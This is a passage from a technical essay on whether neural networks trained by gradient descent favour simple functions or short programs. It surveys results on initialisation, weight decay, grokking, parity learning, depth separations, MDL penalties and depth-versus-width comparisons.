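Earlier studies had found similar biases but could not show that the bias made networks generalise, because they had no way to change it. Mingard and colleagues changed it by varying *σ*_w, the typical size of the random starting weights, in networks that used tanh as their activation function, the rule that each unit applies to its total. Tanh squashes any number smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. In such networks, increasing *σ*_w eventually leads to a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs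 grow from layer to layer. They compared values of *σ*_w from 1 to 8 and found that the bias towards simple functions weakened as *σ*_w increased.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fit every training label, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, networks with large starting weights (*σ*_w = 8) made far more test errors than those with small ones (*σ*_w = 1). When the target was very complex, both did badly. Over a thousand training runs on each target, the networks with small starting weights typically learned a function simpler than the target, and those with large starting weights a more complex one.

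The networks in this comparison differed only in their starting weights. They all had the same number of layers and units and could represent the same functions, so generalisation can get much worse without any change in expressivity or computational power.

Even with the weaker bias at *σ*_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. That wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues measured with *σ*_w at 1. If it falls only as 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ, complex functions are more likely as a group. For example, there are 2⁵⁰ times as many functions of 100 bits as of 50 bits, and each is 2⁴⁵ times less likely, so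 the 100-bit functions are together 32 times more likely than the 50-bit ones.

In a further test, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. For the learner with no bias, test error rose steadily as they raised the limit. For the network with *σ*_w at 1, raising the limit beyond the target's own complexity made little difference, because the network rarely learned complex functions anyway.

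In this small setting, training by gradient descent behaves much like drawing random weights until the network fits the data. Mingard and colleagues took the probability that a random network computes a function of a given complexity, and multiplied it by an estimate of how likely functions of that complexity are to fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that gradient descent found.

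The experiment is good evidence of a bias towards functions whose output lists compress well, but this differs from a bias towards short programs. A short program can generate pseudorandom output, for example, which Lempel-Ziv compression would measure as complex. Other complexity measures gave similar results, but when a function takes only 128 bits to write out in full, the choice of programming language can easily affect program length more than any difference between functions does.

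Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on small sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger starting weights again raised the test error, and so did extra layers, which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. Depth can thus weaken the bias that the argument for stronger models relies on.

They claim only to explain why flexible networks generalise at all, not why one good network generalises better than another. The second question is closer to the one that the argument for stronger models depends on.

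### The bias depends on the parts

Changing *σ*_w, the spread of the starting weights, alters the bias towards simple functions in tanh networks. It hardly affected the bias when Mingard and colleagues used ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues examined random networks without requiring them to fit any data. They found that the bias depends on components such as the activation function and is not inherent in neural networks.

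A neural network's preference for short programs depends on its components, which makes it harder to treat deep learning as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. A designer can't make a network more powerful and assume the preference will survive, because the new design may be more powerful and have a weaker preference, or the reverse. In practice, designers improve image classifiers by choosing convolutional layers or by training on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. These choices add knowledge about images that a general preference for simplicity doesn't supply, at least not with the amounts of data people usually have.

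### From volumes of weights to bits

In an essay, Bushnaq connects counting weight settings to Solomonoff induction. Bushnaq considers a Bayesian learner that starts with equal probability on every setting of the weights within some region. After each example, the learner shifts probability towards the settings that predicted the label well. Because real weights vary continuously, the argument uses the volume of settings instead of their number.

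Choose any setting *w* and any tolerance *ε*. Let *V* be the volume of the whole region, and let *V*_ε(*w*) be the volume of settings whose predictions stay within *ε* bits of *w*'s on every possible input. After *n* predictions,

learner's total loss ≤ total loss of *w* + *nε* + log₂(*V* / *V*_ε(*w*)).

The proof resembles the one for weighted averages of predictors. The settings close to *w* make up *V*_ε(*w*)/*V* of the learner's initial average, and over *n* predictions each loses at most *nε* bits more than *w* does. If they take up one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the region and ε is 0.0001 bits, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than *w* over a million predictions. The logarithm of the volume ratio takes the place of program length in Solomonoff induction.

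Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, studies how quickly a volume like this shrinks as the tolerance falls. If the volume is proportional to *ε*^λ, halving the tolerance adds *λ* bits. The number *λ*, called the learning coefficient, is low when many of a network's weights can change without affecting its output. The standard theory assumes that all the data come from one source, so it only needs settings that perform well on average over that source. Bushnaq's bound doesn't assume this, but it requires a close match on every input, which usually means a smaller volume and more bits.

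Without the assumption about the source, the bound applies out of distribution, but only in a limited sense. Suppose the learner sees 100,000 outdoor photographs of animals and then some indoor ones. The bound limits its total loss, but all 1,100 bits of the excess loss could fall on the indoor photographs. The learner also keeps updating as it is told the labels of the indoor photographs, whereas an ordinary classifier gets no such corrections after training.

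A universal machine can simulate a neural network, so Bushnaq expects a learner that averages over programs to do about as well as one that averages over networks. A learner that averages over networks probably won't match one that averages over programs in general, because the argument counts any family of functions with adjustable numbers as a neural network, including polynomials. It might do so if the networks are recurrent, or are transformers that write out a chain of thought, since these can simulate a universal machine. Bushnaq tried to prove this for such transformers and found it harder than expected.

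### Small weights and short programs

After each update, designers often shrink all the weights slightly, a practice called weight decay. It helps networks generalise, and two recent theorems connect it with simplicity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers with unlimited memory, whose weights are multiples of a fixed step and no larger than a fixed maximum. In the simplest case each weight is either zero or one step up or down, and the size of the weights is just the number that aren't zero. The theorem says that if the shortest program for a function takes *K* bits, then the smallest looped transformer that computes it has about

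*K* / log₂ *K*

non-zero weights, with the ratio between the two approaching one as *K* grows. For a program of a million bits, this is about 50,000 weights.

The division by log₂ *K* arises because the position of a non-zero weight can store information. In a 1,024-by-1,024 table, a non-zero weight has about a million possible positions, so its position can record 20 bits. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, then adds weights that read the pattern and run the program. The number of added weights grows with the program's length, but for long programs it is small compared with the number that store the program. The network needs a loop because without one it would need new weights for every step. In the other direction, a program can describe a network with *n* non-zero weights by listing their positions, which takes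 about log₂ *n* bits per weight.

Musat's result supports premise 3 only for a training method that finds the smallest possible weights, and the theorem does not cover how gradient descent behaves. The penalty also has to be the right strength. For the best trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the program short, the penalty for each non-zero weight should be about the number of bits needed to specify its position, which grows slowly with the complexity of the task.

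Musat also studied what happens as these looped transformers grow, with all weights drawn independently from the same distribution. The results were discouraging for the volume argument. Networks with small weights become vanishingly rare if the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, and almost no network ever outputs anything if that number stays finite. It remains open whether the first case could still give a sensible distribution over functions.

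Halving a function's probability for each non-zero weight it needs doesn't work either. Roughly 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ functions have shortest programs of about a million bits, and each would get a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so the total would be far more than one. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the number of complex functions cancelled the penalty on each one, but here the penalty is much too weak. This is a problem for a learner that draws at random, though not for one that finds the very smallest weights.

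Jacot proves a related result for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. These networks have no loops, so Jacot compares them with circuits. A circuit can only approximate a function of real numbers, and it must grow as the permitted error *ε* shrinks. Suppose its size grows as 1/*ε*^γ. If *γ* is 3, halving the error makes the circuit eight times larger.

Finding the smallest circuit normally seems to require something close to trying them all. Jacot shows that when *γ* is above 2, the set of functions with small circuits is convex up to a constant factor in circuit size, meaning that it contains every average of its members. This is because a circuit can estimate an average of functions by sampling, with many crude approximations and a few accurate ones. The resulting circuit is larger than those for the individual functions by at most a constant factor, however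 many functions there are. Minimising over a convex set is often easy, because small downhill steps don't get stuck at a point that isn't the minimum. Jacot estimates from the error rates of language models that their *γ* is about 18.

Jacot then defines a measure of a network's weights, *R*, in which a weight counts for more if it affects the output more. A network with a small *R* can be pruned to about *R*²/*ε*² connections while changing its output by no more than *ε*. With *R* at 10 and *ε* at 0.1, that leaves about 10,000 connections, ignoring constants and logarithms. Conversely, if a function varies smoothly enough, small circuits for it can be combined into a network with a small *R*.

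Because the two directions do not quite match, minimising *R* guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates would be enough, it might find a circuit with a million. Jacot suspects that such a large gap arises only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. *R* also differs from the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay reduces, and proving that gradient descent can minimise something like *R* remains a goal for future work.

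### Watching complexity rise and fall

Sometimes a network appears to replace a long program with a short one during training. Suppose we train a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Memorising the answers to those pairs takes about 26,000 bits, far more than a rule for adding would take. After a few hundred training steps, the network typically gets every training example right but fails on new pairs. If training continues, it may start to get new pairs right too, but only much later. Power and colleagues discovered this and called it grokking.

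In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured how much information the weights contain as this happens. Compressing the weights directly doesn't work, because they are full of random detail left over from the starting values and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the training error much, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size is an upper limit on the network's complexity. Without the rounding, it was more than ten times larger and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

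Complexity rose while the network was memorising and fell as it began to generalise, at around 100,000 steps. Networks trained without weight decay also memorised the data, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised. The number of weights was constant throughout, so every setting of the weights needed an equally large file before compression, but some compressed to smaller files than others. This is a practical answer to the objection that every setting is a program of the same length.

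These experiments come closer to demonstrating premise 3 than any theorem does, though only on small arithmetic tasks. They also show that whether the premise holds can depend heavily on the details of training. The network could represent the short solution from the start, but gradient descent on the training error alone produced the long one.

DeMoss and colleagues reject the size of the weights as a measure of complexity, since a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complicated than one whose weights are all 1. This doesn't contradict Musat's theorem, which concerns the smallest weights that can compute a function, not the weights a particular network has. But it means that weights shrinking during training isn't enough to show that the program has become shorter.

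Researchers have also looked inside trained networks, and in two cases they found that the network built its answers from small operations in sequence, as a program does. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a transformer that had learned to add numbers as on a clock placed each number at an angle around a circle, then used trigonometric identities to add the angles. In an image classifier, Olah and colleagues traced a detector for dogs' heads back to simpler detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Other detectors in the network reused many of these simpler ones.

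That is evidence for an algorithm, but not yet for a short one, and few networks have been this easy to interpret. It is also unclear whether the algorithm matters, because generalisation depends only on the function that a network computes. A complete table of all 12,769 sums would do as well on the clock task as the trigonometric method. One reply is that gradient descent adjusts a network's weights rather than its function directly, so two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training step. How a network computes its answers therefore affects what it can learn next.

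### Whether a soft preference is enough

Wilson thinks much of the apparent mystery disappears once people recognise that a flexible model can also have a strong inductive bias. With a heavier penalty on higher powers, as in his degree-fifteen example, a polynomial of degree 150 fits simple data reasonably well and can also pass through every point of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues' image classifier behaved in much the same way.

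He supports his case for soft preferences with work on symmetry. Many properties of a molecule stay the same when it rotates, and a designer can either build this into a network as a strict rule or penalise departures from it. The penalty often did as well as the strict rule when the symmetry was exact, and much better when it was only approximate. Guarantees based on compressed size are also meaningful for large networks. One guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, an image classifier with millions of weights has a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

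Wilson also suggests why adding weights might strengthen the preference for simplicity. Solutions that still work after small changes to the weights tend to be simple, and they may take up a larger share of the volume in a larger network, which would make training more likely to find them. But in the toy network with weights of −1, 0 and 1, the share of settings that give the function that is 0 everywhere falls from 56% with one unit to 36% with two and 25% with three, so counting settings alone doesn't establish the effect. Whether size strengthens the bias depends on how the weights are distributed and how training changes them.

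If Wilson is right, a model doesn't have to be computationally powerful to generalise well, since neither the polynomial nor the Gaussian process carries out long sequences of steps. But the kind of simplicity a model prefers still matters. If the input bits are written as 1 and −1, the parity of 1,024 bits is their product, which as a polynomial is a single term of degree 1,024. A soft preference for low powers penalises such a term most, so it would steer a learner away from parity. Since a program can compute parity with a short loop, a soft preference for short programs would favour it, provided that the model can express the loop and training can find it.

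## Short programs that training fails to find

A network can fail to learn a function that it is able to compute. The best-studied example is parity on a hidden subset of the *d* input bits, where each label indicates whether the number of ones in that subset is odd or even. Such a function has a short description and a small circuit, so a learner that could search all short descriptions would need relatively few examples.

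### Why gradient descent misses the subset

Linear algebra finds the subset easily. Suppose there are three input bits, and the string 001 is labelled odd, 011 even and 110 odd. The first label shows that the third bit is in the subset. Since 011 is even, the second bit must be in it too, and since 110 is odd, the first bit must not be. A computer can solve the same problem for 1,024 bits with slightly more than 1,024 examples and roughly a billion simple steps. This method works only if the labels are correct. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) notes that theorists believe the problem is hard when some labels are wrong.

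Gradient descent does much worse, even with perfect labels. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017, *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10*d* units, which is enough to compute the parity of any subset of *d* input bits. Learning became harder as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training.

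The reason lies in the gradient itself. Let *p*(*x*) be the network's output on input *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be the correct label, written as 1 or −1. Let *g*(*x*) be the rate at which the output changes as one particular weight increases. If the error is ½(*p*(*x*) − *h*(*x*))², the gradient for that weight is

average of *p*(*x*)*g*(*x*) − average of *h*(*x*)*g*(*x*).

The hidden subset affects only the average of *h*(*x*)*g*(*x*), which measures how well *g* correlates with the labels.

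Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. The parity of the first ten bits, for example, matches the parity of the first eleven only when the eleventh bit is 0. So a guess that gets ten of the eleven bits right is no better than a coin toss, and the error gives no sign that the learner is close. Geometrically, the 2ᵈ parities are all at right angles to one another, and a single function *g* can't line up with many of them at once. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to the average of *g*². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that, for a randomly chosen subset, the variance of the gradient is at most

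*G*² / 2ᵈ,

where *G* measures how strongly the output responds to the weights. With 30 input bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no more than about *G*/33,000. With 100 bits, it is around *G*/10¹⁵. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights in almost the same direction whichever subset produced the labels.

This bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights. A deeper or wider network could help only by increasing *G*, and doubling *G* makes up for just two extra input bits.

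The difficulty comes from not knowing the subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the input bits. Small subsets are also easier because there are fewer of them. There are 41,664 ways to choose three bits out of 64, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32.

The bound also applies only to the gradient averaged over all inputs, so it doesn't prove that every form of gradient descent must fail, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) stresses. The gradient from a single example depends on that example's label, so a specially designed algorithm could recover the labels from a list of such gradients and then solve the equations. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a version for finite training sets, but they assume that each gradient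 contains a small error, which may be the worst possible one. Their guarantee of failure becomes stronger with more data, because in a small sample two parities may agree on slightly more or less than half of the examples by chance.

### Functions that only deep networks can approximate

Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent at any depth. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) examines whether gradient descent can learn the functions for which depth saves the most units. It studies fractals, which repeat the same pattern at ever smaller scales.

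In the simplest example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Removing the middle third of this range leaves two intervals, removing the middle third of each leaves four, and after *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ. Points in the remaining intervals have one label and points in the gaps have the other. A deep network can fold the left half of the range onto the right half and treat them as one, much as the layers of the sawtooth network do. It needs ten units per layer and about two layers per round, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs a number of units that grows exponentially with *n*.

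How hard the function is to learn depends on which gaps the examples come from. A shallow network can correctly label examples from the wide gaps removed in the early rounds, so it can do much better than guessing if many examples come from those gaps. If all the examples come from the tiny gaps removed in the last round, it is right only about half the time.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that in this last case a deep network usually can't begin to learn either. The graph of a newly initialised ReLU network consists of straight pieces joined at bends. The intervals left after many rounds cover so little of the range that probably none of them contains a bend. The output is therefore a straight line within each interval, and because the two labels are evenly balanced there, their contributions to the gradient cancel. With 34 rounds, for example, a network with 69 layers of ten units can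 label every point correctly. But if its starting weights are chosen by their method, its initial gradient, averaged over all inputs, has at least a 95% chance of being exactly zero. Training on a random sample might move the weights a little, but the error is so flat almost everywhere that this is unlikely to help.

The gaps in this example are about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ wide, too narrow for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the theorem describes an extreme case. But Malach and Shalev-Shwartz saw a similar effect in experiments with 50,000 training examples and a two-dimensional fractal built in only five rounds. When the examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better and used their weights more efficiently, and a wide enough five-layer network made almost no errors. Accuracy dropped sharply as more of the examples came from the smallest gaps. On another fractal, the Sierpinski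 triangle, the choice of gaps made no difference once the network was wide enough.

They conjectured that if shallow networks can barely beat guessing on some task, deep networks won't learn it by gradient descent either. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in which the shallow networks have three layers. With standard starting weights, each function *g* in the gradient formula varies smoothly enough for a three-layer network to approximate it. If the gradient contains a useful signal, some *g* correlates with the labels, and the three-layer network that approximates it must beat guessing. So if no three-layer network can beat guessing, the gradient contains no useful signal. The three-layer network may need a width exponential in the number of inputs, so the theorem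 is most informative for functions of a few inputs. Malach and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can't learn one such function, Telgarsky's sawtooth.

These theorems weaken the argument for more powerful models in the cases where it seemed strongest. The functions for which depth has the largest proven advantage are often ones that shallow networks cannot approximate at all, and gradient descent tends not to learn them. Depth can still help when a shallow network does somewhat better than guessing and a deep one can improve on it, which Malach and Shalev-Shwartz say is common with real data.

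### Functions that a network can learn in stages

In some cases, depth also provably helps after training. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) showed that gradient descent can train a network with two layers of non-linear units to tell whether a point lies inside a ball. For some sources of data, standard gradient descent on a network with one such layer cannot get below a fixed level of error.

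Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, extend this to much deeper networks. With eight inputs that are each 1 or −1, their example is a weighted sum of three parts:

- *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅*x*₆ + *x*₇*x*₈
- *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅*x*₆*x*₇*x*₈
- *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆*x*₇*x*₈

The product of all eight inputs is their parity, which would be hard to find among all possible products. But the products of pairs correlate directly with the label, so the first layer can learn them, and the next layer only has to combine the products already learned. With 1,024 inputs, the function has ten parts, each accounting for a tenth of its variance. A shallow network can learn the short products but not the long ones.

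Ren and colleagues prove that a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs can learn such functions efficiently. They also prove that no network of fixed depth and reasonable width can approximate them closely. The second result assumes that the fixed-depth network's weights are not too large and its activation functions are smooth, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. The deep network needs a special training method that adjusts one weight at a time and finishes each layer before starting the next. So premises 2 and 3 can both hold for the same function, though here that requires a function with easy early stages and a training method that suits them.

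### Supplying the intermediate steps

Kim and Suzuki make parity learnable by labelling each intermediate step, so that the training error covers every step as well as the final answer. They split the parity of *k* hidden bits into *k* − 1 parities of two bits each, arranged like a knockout tournament. A one-layer transformer writes these results one at a time, as in a chain of thought, and can use earlier results in later steps.

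Each step then has only a few thousand possible pairs. With 64 input bits, the first step has 2,016, whereas a learner that sees only the final answer must choose among 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets of 32 bits. The correct pair always predicts its label, while the other pairs do so only about half the time, so the gradient favours the right positions. Kim and Suzuki prove that one step of gradient descent is enough if the number of examples grows slightly faster than *d*² and the model sees the correct results of the earlier steps during training.

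If the model has to use its own earlier results instead, mistakes early in the chain spoil all the later results. Kim and Suzuki still guarantee success in log₂ *k* training steps for *k* hidden bits, or five steps for 32 bits. But they have to round the weights after each update and add a filter that blocks later steps in the chain until the earlier ones give useful results. They also fix part of the network in advance so that it turns the average of two bits into their parity.

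Their experiments separate computational power from training unusually well. All the models had the same one-layer design and 100,000 examples of 64 bits. One was applied 31 times in a row but trained only on the final answer, and it stayed at chance even when the answer depended on 32 bits and the chain was long enough to compute it. Replacing the repetitions with several different layers did not help. A model trained on every step while using its own earlier results improved on the intermediate steps but never on the final answer. Models that were given the correct earlier results, or used the filter, solved the task.

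The main limitation is that whoever writes the intermediate labels must already know the hidden subset, because the labels depend on it. A learner that has to discover the steps itself may still fail. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of small parities in which a model earns a reward only for a correct completion. Standard reinforcement learning fails because the chance of producing a correct completion by luck is exponentially small, but revealing part of the solution makes the task learnable.

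*Learning through Internalization* first trains a one-layer transformer to write out the intermediate steps of computing parity, then shortens the chain a little at a time until the model gives the answer immediately. The network could therefore represent the direct solution all along, but training on the final answer alone could not reach it efficiently.

### Networks that run a learning algorithm

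A network could also learn parity by doing the linear algebra itself. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that does as well as any efficient learning algorithm with a short enough program. It stores the training examples in the weights of its first layer, one example per row. The rest of the network applies the same small filter at every position and in every layer, which is enough to simulate a Turing machine working on the stored examples. With the right filter, the network solves the equations for the subset and uses it to label a new input.

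In the proof, gradient descent only stores the examples and doesn't find this filter. The designer chooses the filter's weights at random, keeps them fixed during training, and tries new random filters until one does well on a separate set of examples. This can work because weight sharing keeps the filter the same size however many input bits there are. Without sharing, the network would need far more weights, and the chance of guessing them all would shrink exponentially as the problem grew.

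The method is still impractical because its constants are far too large, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. For a Turing machine with *s* states, the proof guarantees a success probability of only about *s* to the power −*s*², ignoring a constant in the exponent. With ten states, that is one in 10¹⁰⁰. The theorem does show that a network with loops can learn any efficiently learnable function in polynomial time, but the method replaces gradient descent with something close to trying every short program.

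### Moving away from a perfect solution

Gradient descent may also move a network away from a short program when training starts from one. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) took recurrent networks that predict the next symbol perfectly in simple artificial languages, such as strings of matched parentheses. They trained these networks further on a finite sample and checked whether the predictions stayed perfect.

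They compared several penalties. L1 adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares, much as weight decay does. A minimum description length (MDL) penalty counts the bits needed to write down the whole network, with each weight as a fraction. Under MDL, a weight of 1/10 gets a smaller penalty than 1,117/50,000, even though it is the larger number, because it takes fewer digits to write.

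MDL cannot be used with gradient descent, because the number of bits jumps instead of changing smoothly. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score best. These are the results for matched parentheses and for a tiny fragment of English:

| Penalty | Parentheses: size | Parentheses: extra test loss | English: size | English: extra test loss |
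|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect network at the start | 113 bits | 0% | 870 bits | 0% |
| MDL | 113 bits | 0.1% | 414 bits | 2.0% |
| L1 | 753 bits | 7.5% | 1,215 bits | 12.6% |
| L2 | 1,140 bits | 10.7% | 1,330 bits | 21.0% |
| None, with a limit on size | 353 bits | 15.1% | 2,625 bits | 39.4% |

Without MDL, the networks grew and overfitted the training sample. MDL left the parentheses network almost unchanged and halved the size of the English one, with a small loss of accuracy. When the algorithm could change only the weights, L1 and L2 did about as well as MDL on the simplest languages and came within about one percentage point of it on parentheses. On the English fragment they still did much worse, with an extra test loss of 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2, against 0.8% for MDL.

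Abudy and colleagues also used gradient descent on three of the languages. Test loss rose whether they used L1, L2 or no penalty. On parentheses, the starting network's test loss was 0.8% above the ideal, and it ended 5.0% above with L1, 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% with no penalty. L1 and L2 also raised the training loss, which suggests that they shrank weights the exact solution needed. In the grokking experiments by DeMoss and colleagues, weight decay helped networks find a simpler solution, so this kind of penalty can help or harm depending on the task.

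The study shows that MDL is better for recognising a good solution, but not that it makes one easier to find. The networks started from the correct solution, and an earlier attempt to learn matched parentheses and brackets from scratch with MDL failed because the search was too weak.

### Short programs that no efficient learner can find

A better training method would not help with pseudorandom data, which a short program can generate but no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves that the best efficient model of such data treats them as almost pure noise.

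Suppose a model gives a string *x* of *n* bits the probability *μ*(*x*). Compared with recording the bits one by one, it uses

*f*(*x*) = log₂(1/*μ*(*x*)) − *n*

extra bits. If the model does at least as well as coin-toss predictions on the generator's output, the average of *f* there is zero or less. On real coin tosses, the average is at least zero, because no model can compress them on average. The two averages must be almost equal, or *f* itself would be an efficient test for telling the generator from coin tosses. So both are close to zero, and the model must give nearly the same probability to every string. The proof assumes that the model never gives any string an extremely small probability. Without that assumption, Fortnow proves a slightly weaker version.

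An efficient model can therefore barely compress such data, however it was trained. More layers or a longer chain of thought won't help unless they allow an infeasible amount of computation.

Fortnow also describes a case in which an efficient model exists but efficient training can't find it. Suppose the data consist of pairs, each an encrypted message followed by the original, and every message is encrypted with the same key using a standard cipher such as AES. A network with the key in its weights could predict each original perfectly by decrypting the message before it. Learning those weights from the data would mean breaking the cipher.

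### How much local search matters

Researchers who compare deep learning with Solomonoff induction disagree about how serious these failures are. The comparison often relies on a Bayesian learner, such as the one in Bushnaq's bound, which considers all settings of the weights at once. Gradient descent makes only small changes to the current network. It may favour simple changes, but it can reach a simple solution only if a series of improvements leads there from a random start. If so, the large volume of weights that gives a simple function helps little when no such path exists, and good results from gradient descent are weak evidence of how the Bayesian learner would perform.

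Sceptics suspect that gradient descent would have trouble inventing most mathematical concepts directly. They compare it to evolution, which works through small changes and has had great trouble producing the wheel, which people invented by thinking.

The opposing view is that a system can change greatly through many small steps. It may begin with crude rules for choosing what to try next, improve them as it improves everything else it learns, and eventually acquire formal reasoning. A network with a good enough grasp of language and logic could then work out which bits a hidden parity depends on by solving the equations, without training having to encode those bits in its weights. Fortnow makes the related point that neural networks are poor at multiplying large numbers directly, but language models can write and run a program that does it.

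Both views fit the results on parity. Gradient descent doesn't reliably find the shortest program for a task directly, but it may find a longer program that is good at searching for short ones. This depends on training data that lets the network learn to search in stages, and the limits from cryptography still apply.

### How the failure shows in practice

A training error that stays at the level of guessing is a warning sign, especially if adding layers doesn't help, but it doesn't prove that training will never succeed. In Kim and Suzuki's successful runs, the final answer improved only after the network had almost solved the earlier steps, so the error on that answer stayed flat while the network was learning those steps.

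Some of Abudy and colleagues' networks had test losses close to the ideal but gave zero probability to a symbol that could come next. Such mistakes are easy to miss in a random sample because the strings that reveal them may be rare. The researchers tested the networks on every string up to a certain length, weighted by its probability, and compared the loss with the best possible value.

One can test whether a failure comes from the network or its training by keeping the network the same and making the training easier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did this with sets of small images, each containing a line that slopes up or down. The label depended on whether the number of downward slopes in the set was odd or even. Trained on this label alone, the network learned slowly, and with larger sets it made no progress in 20,000 steps. When they also trained it to recognise each line's slope, it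 learned much faster, and they trained it for only 2,500 steps. The network had enough computational power in both cases, so making it more powerful would not have solved the problem.

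## Comparing deep and shallow networks of equal size

Adding a layer to a network gives it another step of computation, but usually also adds weights, arithmetic and training time. If the deeper network does better on new inputs, any of these could be the reason. A fair comparison of depth has to hold some of the other factors fixed, and the result can depend on which ones.

### What to hold fixed

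Most comparisons of language models fix the number of weights. A standard transformer with *L* layers of width *w* has about 12*Lw*² weights, excluding those that handle the vocabulary. Twelve layers of width 768 have about 85 million weights, and so do 48 layers of width 384. The two networks do about the same amount of arithmetic for each word, but the deeper one does it in four times as many sequential steps, so it runs more slowly on parallel hardware. It also needs more memory during training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) notes that the space for intermediate results grows with depth times width, which doubles in this example.

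Narrowing the whole network also weakens its attention mechanism, the part of each layer that moves information between words. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, avoid this by narrowing only the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each word separately. If the attention part has a width of 512 and the feed-forward part a width of *f*, each layer has 1,024*f* + 1,048,576 weights. All of these networks then have 18.9 million weights:

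| Layers | Weights per layer | Feed-forward width |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 million | 5,120 |
| 6 | 3.1 million | 2,048 |
| 12 | 1.6 million | 512 |
| 18 | 1.0 million | 0 |

With 18 layers, attention uses up all the weights, so a very deep network of fixed size may do badly because its layers are too narrow, even if the extra steps are useful. Networks with the same number of weights can also do different amounts of computation. By the formula that Petty and colleagues use, the 12-layer network does about 14% more arithmetic than the 6-layer one on a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

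Researchers can also compare networks that have the same training loss. This control matters when a model is trained on each piece of data only once, as language models often are. Each batch of text is then new to the model, so the training loss already measures performance on new text. For this reason, *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) uses training loss in place of a separate validation loss.

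Suppose a shallow model ends such a run with a loss of 3.2 on both training and test text, and a deep model ends with 3.0 on both. The deep model predicts new text better, but neither model does worse on new text than on its training text, so the deep model's advantage may come entirely from fitting the training data better. These losses don't show which model would do better on new inputs if both fitted the training data equally well, which depends on their inductive biases. Finding out requires comparing models with equal training losses, or testing them on data from a different source.

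### Depth and low-rank functions

Depth can change which function a network learns without changing which functions it can represent. The simplest example is a linear network, which has no activation functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix (a table of weights), and multiplying several matrices gives another matrix. If the middle layers are wide enough, a linear network with ten layers can therefore compute the same functions as one with a single layer.

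A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its rank is the number of perpendicular directions in which the stretch is not zero. Matrices of low rank have short descriptions. A matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns normally takes a million numbers to write down, but if its rank is one, every row is a multiple of the same row, so about 2,000 numbers are enough.

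Suppose a linear network has to fill in the missing number *x* in a table whose top row is *x*, 2 and whose bottom row is 2, 1. Both 4 and 1 fit the three known numbers. If *x* is 4, the top row is twice the bottom row, so the rank is one and the only stretch is 5. If *x* is 1, there are two stretches, 3 and 1.

With weight decay, training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If *L* layers together stretch their input by a factor of *s*, this sum is smallest when each layer stretches by the *L*th root of *s*. The squared weights then add up to *Ls*^(2/*L*).

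| Missing number | Stretches | Squared weights, two layers | Squared weights, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6.9 + 4 = 10.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 8.9 |

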